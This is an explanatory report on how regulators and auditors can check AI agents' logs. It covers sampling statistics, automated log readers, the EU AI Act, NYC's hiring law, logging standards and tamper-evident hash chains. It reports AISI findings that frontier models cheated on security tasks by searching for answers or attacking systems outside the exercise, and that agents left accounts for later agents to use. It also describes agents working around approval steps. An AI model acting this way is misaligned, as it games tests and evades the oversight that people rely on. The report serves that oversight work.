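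AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model in its analysis sometimes tried to cheat on security tasks, for instance by searching the internet for solutions or attacking systems outside the exercise. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI treats these figures as lower bounds because its automated reader may have missed some attempts.

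These logs don't show how an agent would behave in circumstances it never faced. For the July test, AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off filters against misuse, and it says it cannot yet tell how likely the same behaviour is in other conditions. The greater worry for a regulator is that a log may show no misconduct only because the agent never encountered conditions that would have led to it.

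In 13 of the airline benchmark's sound tasks, the simulated customer keeps pressing for an exception to the rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal overall scores, but Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. If no customer had pressed for an exception, an auditor could have read all the logs from both models without finding this difference.

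### How many clean runs are enough?

An auditor can rarely read every run, but a random sample with no violations can put a likely upper limit on how common violations are. If a share *p* of all runs contain a violation, the chance that one randomly chosen run is clean is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* such runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5%, the auditor can reject *p* as too high. The highest rate the auditor can't reject, called the 95% upper bound, solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. It is approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

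If 300 randomly chosen runs show no violations, the auditor can put the upper bound on the violation rate at 1%. That may not be very reassuring, because at a company with a million runs a month, a 1% rate would mean 10,000 violations a month. To lower the bound to one run in 10,000, the auditor would need 30,000 runs with no violations.

Small samples can miss fairly common problems. Someone who read 20 of AISI's 122 runs, chosen at random, would have had about a 15% chance of missing all ten bad ones.

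The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every violation. If the auditor catches only 90% of them, 300 apparently clean runs put the upper limit on the violation rate at 1.1% instead of 1%. The company must not choose the sample, and the result applies only to the set of runs the auditor sampled from. The auditor needs a new sample for a new version of the model or a new kind of customer.

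The auditor also cannot safely extend the bound to next month if runs influence one another. In AISI's July test, one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so a single bad run made others more likely. Wynne and Ududec had no such sampling plan in their 2025 study and listed one among the improvements they wanted.

### Why most alarms can be false

Software can read far more runs than people can. At NIST, the US standards agency, several AI models review each transcript alongside the intended solution and rate their confidence in each suspected problem from 1 to 10. NIST's published counts include only problems with an average rating of at least 5. On a set of 40 security tasks, NIST found three cases of GPT-5 solving a task by finding the answer online and one case of OpenAI's o3 doing so.

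The difficulty comes when violations are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 runs contain violations, and an automated reader detects 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the runs without violations.

| | Runs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 100 | 90 |
| Clean runs | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,089 |

Of the 10,089 flagged runs, only 90 are real violations, or fewer than one in a hundred. At ten minutes per flag, one person would need nearly 1,700 hours to check them all. A company that reported 10,089 suspected violations would greatly overstate its problem, and staff who had dismissed the first 500 flags might well stop reading carefully.

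The same reader would score very well in a test where violations were common. With 300 violations in 1,000 runs, it would flag 277 runs, and 270 of those flags would be correct. So the 87% to 100% agreement that Kapoor and colleagues measured is weak evidence of how their reader would perform on rare violations.

A second automated reader could help. If it had the same error rates as the first but made unrelated mistakes, both would flag about 181 runs, 81 of them correctly. But two language models may well make the same mistakes, so the gain would probably be smaller.

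*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) explains how to test language-model readers before relying on them. The guide comes from AISI, its American counterpart CAISI, the evaluation group METR and several other institutions. In its running example, a keyword search for refusals, using words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", missed many of them because models refuse in varied language. A language-model reader then matched a researcher's own labels almost perfectly on 400 samples, with an F1 score of 0.998. But an agent that quietly works around an approval step may be harder to recognise than a refusal.

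Dubois and colleagues also advise checking runs that the reader did not flag, to find out what it misses. This works poorly for very rare violations. In the example above, ten missed violations are spread among 989,911 unflagged runs, so a random sample of a few hundred would almost certainly contain none of them. Dubois and colleagues suggest first gathering likely cases with a broader scan, or adding artificial examples. An auditor who plants 50 known violations and sees the reader catch 45 can roughly estimate how often it misses them, if real violations resemble the planted ones.

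### Ethical rules and ethical judgements

Some ethical rules are as easy to check as a rule about email approvals. For example, if a company screens job applicants with software, a program can check whether the company told each applicant about the software before the screening and whether a person reviewed each rejection, as company policy requires.

People have to judge whether the notice was clear, the review serious and the decision fair, but a log can supply evidence. If it shows that one reviewer approved 200 rejections in ten minutes, few people would call the review serious. Somebody still has to decide what a fair process requires, because a log can't determine that. Kirgis and colleagues recommend that companies that deploy agents define what counts as a dangerous failure, because they know their customers and their legal duties. Applied to fairness, this would let the employer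 set the standard, although the rejected applicants have at least as much at stake.

Discrimination is harder to find because a single log entry seldom reveals it. An entry might show that the software deducted points for an applicant's sex, but more often each decision looks reasonable by itself. For example, the log may show every step of the calculation that gave an applicant a score of 61, below the cut-off of 65.

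A difference in how software treats men and women becomes clear only when someone compares many applicants. Suppose the software accepts 400 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women. The women's acceptance rate is three-quarters of the men's, and chance is very unlikely to explain a gap this size among so many applicants. If the software had accepted four of ten men and three of ten women, the rates would be the same as before, but the gap could easily be due to chance.

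To make this comparison, the auditor has to know each applicant's sex. The employer may have kept that information out of the system so that the software could not use it. The software can still discriminate, because other details, such as a women's college or a career break, can stand in for sex, but the auditor cannot measure the gap without knowing who is male and who is female. A complete log of the software's inputs and outputs could therefore be useless for this purpose until someone linked it to sensitive data about the applicants.

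Even a well-measured gap doesn't show on its own whether the software is unfair. That also depends on whether the score predicts job performance, and whether the employer could have used an equally good test that excluded fewer women.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City tried to require this kind of comparison through Local Law 144, which it enacted in December 2021, according to AGORA's *NYC Local Law 144*. The law took effect in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls it the first in the world to require companies to carry out and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms. Employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion must commission a study of whether outcomes differ between groups, publish the results and tell candidates about the tool. The audits cover only race and gender, so an audit could find no problems with a tool that screens out disabled applicants.

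Few audits appeared at first. That September, Fleischer-Black reported in *NYC AI Audit Law* that tips and searches had turned up published results from only five companies. The low number is hard to interpret because the law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Someone who finds no audit on an employer's website can't tell whether the employer broke the law or uses no such tool.

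The city also had trouble telling whether companies complied with the law. In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of the city department that enforces it. The audit called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's guide for employers, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Nobody had yet established that those companies broke the law.

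The Comptroller's announcement, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), gives a reason for the difference. The department struggled most when an employer had neither disclosed its use of AI nor posted an audit. In those cases applicants often did not know that software had screened them, so they had no reason to complain. The department has committed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

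Better employer logs would not have solved this problem, because the department did not know which employers to ask for them. The companies that sell hiring software know who their customers are, so a regulator with access to their sales records could at least list employers to check without waiting for them to come forward.

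## What do laws and standards already require?

New York City's hiring law relies on audits that employers publish, while the European Union's AI Act relies more on records. The Act requires companies to build automatic logging into the AI systems that it classes as high-risk, and it lets authorities demand the logs. No company has to follow these logging rules yet.

The rules were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses. The EU postponed them with an amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The text of that law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the changes. The logging duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the products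 covered by its Annex I.

### Which agents the EU rules cover

Under the EU AI Act, whether an AI system is high-risk depends on its purpose, not on how capable or independent it is. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring, border control and remote biometric identification. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as the one on medical devices, and AI that performs a safety function in products covered by those laws can also be high-risk.

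The lists cover an agent that ranks job applicants, but not the email agent from the earlier examples or most coding and customer service agents. The Act's logging rules leave operators of agents outside both lists free to log everything or nothing.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows an exemption for systems whose use is listed in Annex III but that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task. A tool that converts CVs into a standard format might qualify, but a system that profiles people never does. A provider that relies on the exemption must write down its reasoning and show it to an authority on request, but the authority may have no logs to check that reasoning against.

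Article 12 also doesn't cover general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, because it applies to systems. The developers of these models have separate duties, mainly to document the model. The logging duties arise when somebody builds the model into a high-risk system.

Under the EU AI Act, a company that buys a general-purpose agent and sets it to rank job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the provider's duties. The original supplier must then help with information and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system, which it can do with a line in its terms. The Act separately requires a provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the access the provider needs, so a careful company would settle who hands over which logs before it uses the agent.

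The July amendments narrowed the rules further. AI that only assists users, optimises performance or adds convenience no longer counts as a safety component. The amendments also moved machinery to a part of Annex I where the product law takes precedence, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. Article 12 will therefore not apply directly to most AI in machines.

### What a high-risk system has to record

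The first paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 12*, the Commission's online copy of the logging rule, requires that high-risk systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". The second paragraph requires the system to be able to record events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or in which someone has substantially modified it;
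- helping the provider to monitor the system after selling it;
- helping the deployer to monitor the system in use.

For the agent that ranks applicants, relevant events might include a switch to a new model version, an application that the software could not read, or a recruiter overruling a score. These examples are guesses. Article 12 does not name any events for hiring software, so the provider has to work out which ones matter.

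The Act does name fields for remote biometric identification, which means picking people out at a distance by comparing their faces or other traits with a database. The log must be able to hold at least:

- the start and end of each period of use;
- the database that the system searched;
- the input data that led to a match;
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

The last field supports the rule that nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Police who search recorded footage must also document each use in the case file and show this documentation to the authorities on request, leaving out sensitive operational details.

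An investigator could use these four fields to find out who confirmed a match that led to a wrongful arrest, but the fields are much less useful for measuring the system's accuracy. Suppose cameras scan 100,000 passers-by and produce 50 matches, 40 of which are wrong. An auditor could see that 80% of the matches were wrong, but not that the system had wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 2,500, because the number of people scanned is not a required field. Recording that number would let the auditor calculate the rate without storing anyone else's face. The auditor would still need a controlled test to find out how many wanted people the system had missed.

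### How long companies keep the logs

Providers (Article 19) and deployers (Article 26) must each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep the logs with the other records that financial services law requires. Where relevant, the provider's instructions must explain how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs.

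Who controls the logs depends on where the system runs. If a vendor hosts the hiring agent on its own servers, the vendor, rather than the employer, may hold nearly all the logs. If the agent also consults an outside background-check service, that service's logs may be under neither company's control.

Six months is short compared with the ten years that providers must keep technical documentation. Suppose the agent rejects an applicant on 10 January 2028, and she learns in September that it scored other women unusually low as well. If six months was a suitable retention period for the log, both companies could have lawfully deleted it in July. An authority could still read how the provider designed and tested the system, but might have no record of what the agent did with her application.

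### When authorities can demand the logs

Under Article 21, an authority that gives its reasons can require a provider to hand over the logs the provider controls. A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU who can also supply them.

Article 74 gives market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, full access to a provider's documentation and its training and testing data. They can see the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. Article 74 doesn't mention logs, so Article 21 is the clearer basis for requesting them. The authorities also have general powers to demand information under the EU's product safety laws.

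The rules for deployers are vaguer. Deployers must cooperate with authorities, but Article 21 applies only to providers. This could matter when an employer runs the hiring agent on its own machines and holds the only log of what it did. An equality body that suspects discrimination can ask the market surveillance authority for information, and the authority must request it from the provider or deployer where necessary.

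The amendments strengthened the powers of the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. It alone now oversees most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Exceptions include critical infrastructure and parts of finance and policing. According to Osborne Clarke's text, the AI Office can order such a provider to explain its system and to retain any data needed to assess compliance. It can appoint independent outside auditors to help. A company that defies a formal demand for information risks penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. An order to retain data could prevent the loss of a log after six months, but only if the order arrives while the log still exists.

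Providers must report serious incidents, usually within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died. While investigating, a provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule protects the system as evidence, but it doesn't explicitly cover the logs.

None of these provisions entitles a rejected applicant, a customer or an independent researcher to read the logs. An outsider who suspects a violation has to persuade an authority to ask for the logs.

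### Does Article 12 ask for the right records?

Zhao criticises Article 12 for requiring companies to record events without specifying which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. A provider could log every start-up, error and software update of a hiring agent without recording whether a person had reviewed each rejection.

One reply is that a general law should leave such detail to technical standards. The same article covers insulin pumps, credit scoring and face recognition, which have almost no useful log fields in common, and experts can revise a standard more easily than a parliament can amend a law. EU product law divides the work this way. Once the Commission has cited a European standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. The strength of the reply therefore depends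 on what the standards require.

Two logging standards are in development. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 supplies the technical foundation, while the European standard prEN 18229-1 connects it to the Act. ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft by June 2026 and, according to Zhao, moved to the formal approval stage on 28 August. The European draft went out to national standards bodies for comment in May 2026. Its planned publication date is 30 May 2027, only six months before the first logging duties begin.

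CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the European draft, partly answers Zhao's criticism. It interprets "traceability" in Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct enough of a system's functioning from the logs to verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. An auditor could test both claims. The draft also counts an expected change that doesn't happen as an event, so a company could log that no recruiter had reviewed a rejection.

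The European draft also bases the required detail of the log on the possible harm. For instance, the provider must consider whether a harm is irreversible and, if so, keep the logs until somebody could identify the harm and trace its cause. If the provider had treated wrongful rejection as irreversible, the log in the earlier example would probably have been kept until September.

Other definitions require less logging. For remote biometric identification, the draft defines operational use as the continuous period in which the system is active and identifying people. A camera network that ran for a week without stopping might therefore have to log only one start time and one end time.

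ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), an earlier draft of the international standard, sorts the triggers for a log entry into three groups. Some come from ordinary operation, such as a software error, a user's request or the outcome of that request. Others come from automated monitoring, such as signs of an attack or unwanted bias. The rest come from people overseeing the system. The draft has no separate trigger for a tool call or handing a task to another agent, although a provider could log both under the broader headings.

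VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary from the German electrical engineering association, describes the log fields. The log of an error, for example, should include the failed operation, any retries, the fallback and whether the system alerted a person. That would preserve some of the steps that Nian and colleagues worry about losing. But the draft imposes no fixed format, and the data structure in its annex is only an example, so two hiring companies could both follow the draft and still produce logs that a regulator could not easily compare. The draft also sets conditions for access by outsiders, such as secure storage and later deletion, but leaves open who is entitled to that access.

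According to the introduction to the ISO/IEC draft, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running. This supports the view that a law shouldn't list the fields, but it also suggests that the standards won't list them either and that the provider will make most of the choices. Zhao had not been able to read either standard, so the criticism is about the Act. Judging by these drafts, the standards address only part of that criticism. They give the provider a method for choosing what to log, but the provider may still leave out a record that an authority needs.

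### Spain's guide to choosing what to log

Companies that cannot wait for the standards can use a non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA, 2025). The agency developed it in a pilot programme with companies and potential regulators. The guide predates the July 2026 amendments.

AESIA's method starts from the company's list of risks and the measures it has taken against them. For each measure, the company decides whether it needs a record as evidence that an event happened. If so, it sets the record's objective and scope, chooses the fields, and names the people responsible. The guide lists 19 common kinds of content, including the model version and settings, the inputs and their source, the outputs, and links to other records.

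In one worked example, an AI system gives insulin to people with diabetes. Its log records the time, type and amount of each dose, the patient's blood glucose before and after, any alerts, and changes to the prescription. An investigator could use the log to check whether the system had given insulin to someone whose glucose was already too low. The provider chooses what to log by starting from a specific danger and asking what evidence would reveal it, which is close to what Zhao recommends.

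The example about promoting employees is less convincing, because the system is supposed to raise an alert if it often promotes candidates of a particular gender or ethnicity, but the candidate details suggested for the log are ones such as education, experience and skills. The July amendments make the missing data somewhat easier to obtain by letting deployers as well as providers process data such as ethnicity when strictly necessary to detect or correct bias.

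### Draft guidance from NIST and the IETF

NIST published two relevant drafts in the summer of 2026. Neither would require a company to log what an agent does.

*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), also known as NIST AI 300-1, provides templates that developers can use to describe their work to the public. It is a "zero draft", a preliminary text that NIST plans to pass to a standards organisation after further comments (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation*, 2026). The comment period closed on 16 September, and NIST has said that the next revision may be final.

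The templates cover datasets and models. NIST had considered including whole AI systems, but its *Extended Outline* (2025) proposed leaving them out. This is a serious gap for agents, because an agent's conduct also depends on its tools, its permissions and any approval step. A company could fill in every field of the model template correctly and still not disclose that its agent can send emails without asking anyone. Zhao notes that the templates have no defined field for approval steps, and has asked NIST to add a question about what determines whether a model's chosen action takes effect.

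The second draft, NIST AI 200-2, covers how to evaluate AI systems and warns that benchmarks often measure proxies. In another comment to NIST, Zhao asked that evaluation records name exactly what was tested, because otherwise a buyer can't tell whether a result applies to the product on sale.

The Internet Engineering Task Force has come closer to a rule for agents' logs. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues started as a proposal from six individuals. By September 2026 one of the organisation's working groups had adopted it under the name AI Identity Management System, or AIMS. Adoption means that the group has agreed to develop the text, which still has to go through review before it could become a standard. Its seven minimum items for an audit record are:

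1. the agent's authenticated identity;
2. the person or system on whose behalf it acts, if any;
3. the resource or tool it uses;
4. the action requested and the decision to allow or refuse it;
5. the time, and an identifier that links the entry to other logs;
6. any evidence about the state of the agent's software, or about risk, that influenced the decision;
7. any later step to withdraw the permission or repair the damage.

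This list is far more specific than Article 12, and AIMS also requires that audit records reveal tampering. The fourth item leaves out details such as an email's recipient. Zhao points out that OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, asks companies to log those details.

AIMS leaves each company to decide which policies its agents must follow and how to judge compliance. Because it is a draft, its requirements bind only those who choose to implement it, unless a law, a regulator or a customer's contract makes them mandatory.

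### Financial rules that already apply

Financial firms in the United States already have to keep many records, whatever software they use. They need to determine when an AI system's output counts as one of those records.

*AI compliance* (Diana, Craparo and colleagues, 2026), a discussion among three lawyers and a compliance specialist, describes how firms decide which AI output to keep. FINRA, the industry body that supervises US brokerage firms, treats a chatbot's exchanges with the public as communications, and brokers must generally keep their business communications for three years. It is harder to tell whether other AI output counts as a record. Output that shows a firm carried out a compliance check may well be one, but a draft that an employee edits and saves elsewhere may not be.

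The speakers think many financial firms are taking more risk than usual because their legal departments don't want to delay the adoption of AI. Some firms keep employees' chatbot exchanges for longer than normal in case a regulator later asks for them, but they keep them in ordinary office software rather than in archives that prevent changes. These are the impressions of advisers, one of whom works for a company that sells archiving services, and they give no figures on how common the practice is.

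FINRA's 2026 oversight report suggests that firms consider logging prompts and outputs and tracking which model version they used and when. It also warns that an agent's many steps can make its results hard to trace. The report creates no new legal duties, but a firm that ignored the suggestion might struggle to explain an agent's mistake to FINRA.

Starting 1 May 2027, Canada's financial supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, will ask banks and insurers under Guideline E-23 to keep an inventory of their models, including AI models, and to document how they assess and monitor them. *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* (Friesen, 2026) describes this as having to prove to regulators how AI makes decisions. An inventory shows a supervisor which models a bank uses and who is responsible for them, but the supervisor would need a log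 of the individual case to find out why one customer didn't get a loan.

### Laws on the largest AI developers

California and New York regulate the companies that develop the most powerful models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which has applied since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. They may remove sensitive passages from the documents they publish, but must keep the full versions for five years. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours.

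Neither law requires companies to log what their deployed agents do. Both give companies a reason to keep a log, because a company can't report an incident it never noticed. Even with full transcripts, AISI's staff overlooked their own agents' misconduct for three days. But the reporting duty may also lead a less scrupulous company to avoid awkward reports by not looking too closely.

### Who must keep what

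The table covers binding laws and supervisors' rules, including those that have not yet taken effect. It leaves out the voluntary standards.

| Who | Applies from | What they must keep | For how long | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Providers of high-risk AI in the EU | 2 December 2027 (Annex III uses) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I products) | Logs under their control, from a system able to record events relevant to risk, modification and monitoring | A suitable period of at least six months | National authorities that give reasons; the AI Office for systems it supervises |
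| Deployers of high-risk AI in the EU | The same dates | The system's logs, where under their control | A suitable period of at least six months | No specific right to the logs, but deployers must cooperate with authorities |
| Providers and deployers of remote biometric identification in the EU | 2 December 2027 | Logs that also cover periods of use, database searched, inputs that led to a match, and people who verified it | A suitable period of at least six months | As for other high-risk systems |
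| EU financial institutions that provide or deploy high-risk AI | The same dates as other high-risk AI | The same logs, as part of their financial records | The period in financial services law | Usually their financial supervisor |
| US brokerage firms | Already in force | Business communications, including chatbots' exchanges with the public | Generally three years | FINRA and the Securities and Exchange Commission |
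| Canadian banks and insurers under federal supervision | 1 May 2027 | An inventory of models, with documentation | No fixed number of years | The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions |
| Large frontier developers in California | 1 January 2026 | Full versions of safety documents that they publish with passages removed | Five years | The public sees the edited versions; incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services |

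## How can an outsider tell whether a log is true and complete?

A company can keep its logs for as long as the law requires and still hand over a false account. Someone may have changed the entries after an incident, or the software may never have recorded what mattered. Cryptography exposes later changes using few resources, provided that somebody outside the company takes part, but it does very little to reveal events that were never logged.

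### How a hash chain exposes an edit

A hash function turns any piece of data, from a single word to a whole film, into a short code of fixed length. The same data always produces the same code, and changing one character produces a completely different code. Tamper-evident logging relies on the assumption that nobody can find two different pieces of data with the same code.

In a hash chain, the logging software computes each entry's code from the entry's text together with the previous entry's code. Ojewale and colleagues, for example, use a hash function called SHA-256 and put the word "GENESIS" where the first entry's previous code would go. Suppose an agent that handles refunds has written three entries. (The codes here are invented, and real ones are much longer.)

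| Entry | Text | Previous code | Own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00 Clerk approves a refund of $40 | GENESIS | 7c1e |
| 2 | 09:01 Agent pays a refund of $400 | 7c1e | b58a |
| 3 | 09:02 Agent closes the case | b58a | 2f90 |

The agent paid ten times what the clerk approved. An employee who wants to hide this changes $400 to $40 in entry 2. An auditor's software then recomputes every code in the chain from the start. Entry 1 still gives 7c1e, but the edited entry 2 gives e306 instead of the b58a recorded in the log, so the software reports a mismatch at entry 2.

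The employee can replace the stored code with e306, but entry 3 still has b58a as its previous code, so the mismatch moves there. To remove it, the employee has to recompute entry 3 as well, which gives 91d4. Entry 3 is the last one, so every link in the chain (7c1e, e306, 91d4) now verifies.

Rewriting a longer log takes hardly any more effort. *AuditWeave* (2026) describes a logging tool that records about 44,600 hash-chained entries a second on one processor core. At that speed, someone could rebuild a chain of a million entries in about 22 seconds.

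### Checkpoints and signatures

An auditor could detect the employee's rewrite if someone outside the company had received the code 2f90 at 09:02. That code depends on all three entries, so it serves as a checkpoint for the whole log. The auditor would recompute the rewritten chain, get 91d4 instead, and know that somebody had changed the history. The company can send these checkpoints to a regulator without revealing anything about its customers.

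A checkpoint protects only the entries that came before it. If the company sends one every midnight, the employee has until midnight to rewrite that day's entries.

A log can also be protected with a digital signature. The signer uses a private key to produce a code for a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. This stops a stranger from forging the log, but not the company, which holds the private key and can sign the rewritten chain as easily as the original. Nian and colleagues put signed logs at the top of their integrity scale, but a buyer should still ask who holds the key and who holds the checkpoints.

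Signatures are more useful on the checkpoints. If the company signed the code 2f90 when sending it to the regulator, it can't later claim that the regulator made the code up.

Much of this goes back to *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999), which describes how to protect the log on a machine that an attacker might capture, such as an electronic wallet. The wallet and a bank's computer start with a shared secret key. The wallet authenticates each entry with the current key, then hashes that key to make the next one and erases the old one. An attacker who captures the wallet at 15:00 finds only the current key, and can't run the hash function backwards to recover an earlier key and forge an entry for 14:00. The bank keeps the first key, so it can regenerate all the others and check every entry.

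Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge in an earlier version of the work, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, that once attackers control a machine, they can make it log whatever they want. Cryptography can reveal that someone deleted entries, but it can't prevent the deletion. To prevent it, they suggest hardware that produces a record nobody can erase, such as a printer, and they mention that Cliff Stoll once attached one to a networked computer for this purpose.

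The wallet scheme works only if the machine can be trusted until someone captures it. A company could keep the old keys to falsify its own log. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) assumes instead that the party keeping the log is untrustworthy from the start. In its scheme, outside auditors, at least one of whom must be honest, collect signed checkpoints and regularly demand proof that the log is still consistent with those checkpoints.

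Those auditors also have to compare checkpoints with one another. Otherwise a dishonest company could show one history to its regulator and another to its customer, and both would pass verification. Crosby and Wallach argue that a log nobody checks isn't tamper-evident, however sophisticated its cryptography.

### Proving that one entry lies among a million

A hash chain is inconvenient for an outsider checking a single entry. To prove that the $400 refund belongs to the log behind a checkpoint, the company has to supply data for every later entry too. Crosby and Wallach estimate that this could take 800 megabytes for a randomly chosen event in a log of 80 million. Their own method, which builds on an older way of arranging hashes called a Merkle tree, needs 3 kilobytes.

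transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains the tree with four records. Call their hashes A, B, C and D. The software hashes A and B together to get AB, hashes C and D together to get CD, and then hashes AB and CD together to get a single code at the top. The outsider holds only this top code.

To prove that the third record is in the log, the company supplies the record itself and two codes, D and AB. The outsider then takes three steps:

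1. hash the record, which gives C;
2. hash C with D, which gives CD;
3. hash AB with CD, and compare the result with the top code.

If anyone had altered the record, C would be different, and so would CD and the top code.

Proving that one entry belongs to a log of four takes two supplied hashes. A log of eight takes three, and each further doubling adds one more. Since 2²⁰ = 1,048,576, the proof for one entry among a million takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The outsider also sees only the entry being checked, which helps when the others concern other people.

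The same structure can show that a log has only grown. The company supplies a few codes from which the outsider can recompute both yesterday's top code and today's. If both match, today's log starts with all of yesterday's entries in the same order.

These methods already work on a very large scale. According to *Right to History* (2026), public logs built on Merkle trees now protect billions of the digital certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers.

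### What it costs to protect an agent's log

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines these methods in one system for AI agents. For each action, the recorder keeps what the model proposed, which policy checks ran, who approved it, what actually ran and what changed. It links the entries in a hash chain and builds a Merkle tree from each batch of 100. It joins each tree's top code to that of the previous batch and publishes the result on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party can rewrite.

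The researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten different positions and counted how often their software noticed.

| What the attacker did | Hash chain only | Chain and Merkle trees | Chain, trees and published checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited an entry | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Deleted an entry | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Swapped entries | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
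| Presented a different but self-consistent history | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The chain alone did not detect changes to the last entry, because no later entry depended on it. The bottom row shows the rewritten refund log again, and only a checkpoint outside the company's control revealed the rewriting.

For each entry, the full system took a median of 47.6 microseconds and stored 512 bytes, compared with 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. About one entry in 100 took roughly 30 milliseconds, because the software had to build and sign a checkpoint. Even if the agent waited for every checkpoint, a task with 1,000 tool calls would take only about a third of a second longer. At the fees the researchers assumed, publishing the checkpoints for 100,000 entries would cost about $2.30 on a low-cost network, or $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain.

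Other prototypes also add little delay. *AuditWeave* takes 22.42 microseconds per entry, 93 times as long as the 0.24 microseconds needed to add it to an unprotected list, but a single step by an agent typically takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds. The system in *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) also checks each action against the agent's permissions, and it adds about 2.7 milliseconds to a minimal task. The developers made these measurements themselves, mostly on artificial workloads, but even if the true delays were ten times as long, most users wouldn't notice them.

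A regulated company probably doesn't need the blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend it for disputes between organisations that never agreed on a neutral party. They accept that a timestamping service or a shared log may be cheaper and simpler where an auditor already exists, although they didn't test either. A regulator could also receive the checkpoints directly.

### Why an intact log can still be incomplete

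Bindschaedler and colleagues say their recorder does not aim for completeness. It protects the entries it receives but can't verify that it received them all. Suppose the refund agent had made another payment at 09:01 through a tool that the harness doesn't record. The three entries would have the same codes, the regulator's checkpoint would still match, and a Merkle proof for any of the three would still succeed.

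Accountants treat truth and completeness as separate questions. Under the auditing standard ISA 315, "occurrence" means that the recorded events happened, and "completeness" means that the books include every event. A hash chain shows only that the entries haven't changed since someone wrote them, and that person may have written something false or left events out.

Zhao gives a short proof that an auditor cannot tell from a log alone whether it is complete. Suppose an agent's log shows two emails, each with a valid approval. In one possible history, the agent sent only those two. In another, it also sent a third email without approval, and the log left it out. An auditor who reads only this log sees the same records in both cases, so they must give the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first. An auditor who must never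 be wrong can only answer "undecidable".

A log written only by the audited company can never support the claim that all of an agent's actions complied with policy. However many compliant actions it shows, the agent might have taken another that broke the policy and went unrecorded. Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints don't change this, because they depend only on the entries the company submitted, and those would be the same whether or not such an action happened.

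The company's own log can still be evidence against it, as it was with the email to the press address. Zhao proves this for a company that may leave actions out but never invents them. If the company might also invent actions, the auditor would be less sure of a violation and no closer to confirming compliance.

"Never wrong" may be too strict a standard, since courts and accountants routinely accept less than certainty. An auditor might reasonably believe a company's log if its managers would go to prison for falsifying it. But that confidence comes from the threat of prison, so the same log would deserve less trust if the company faced no penalty.
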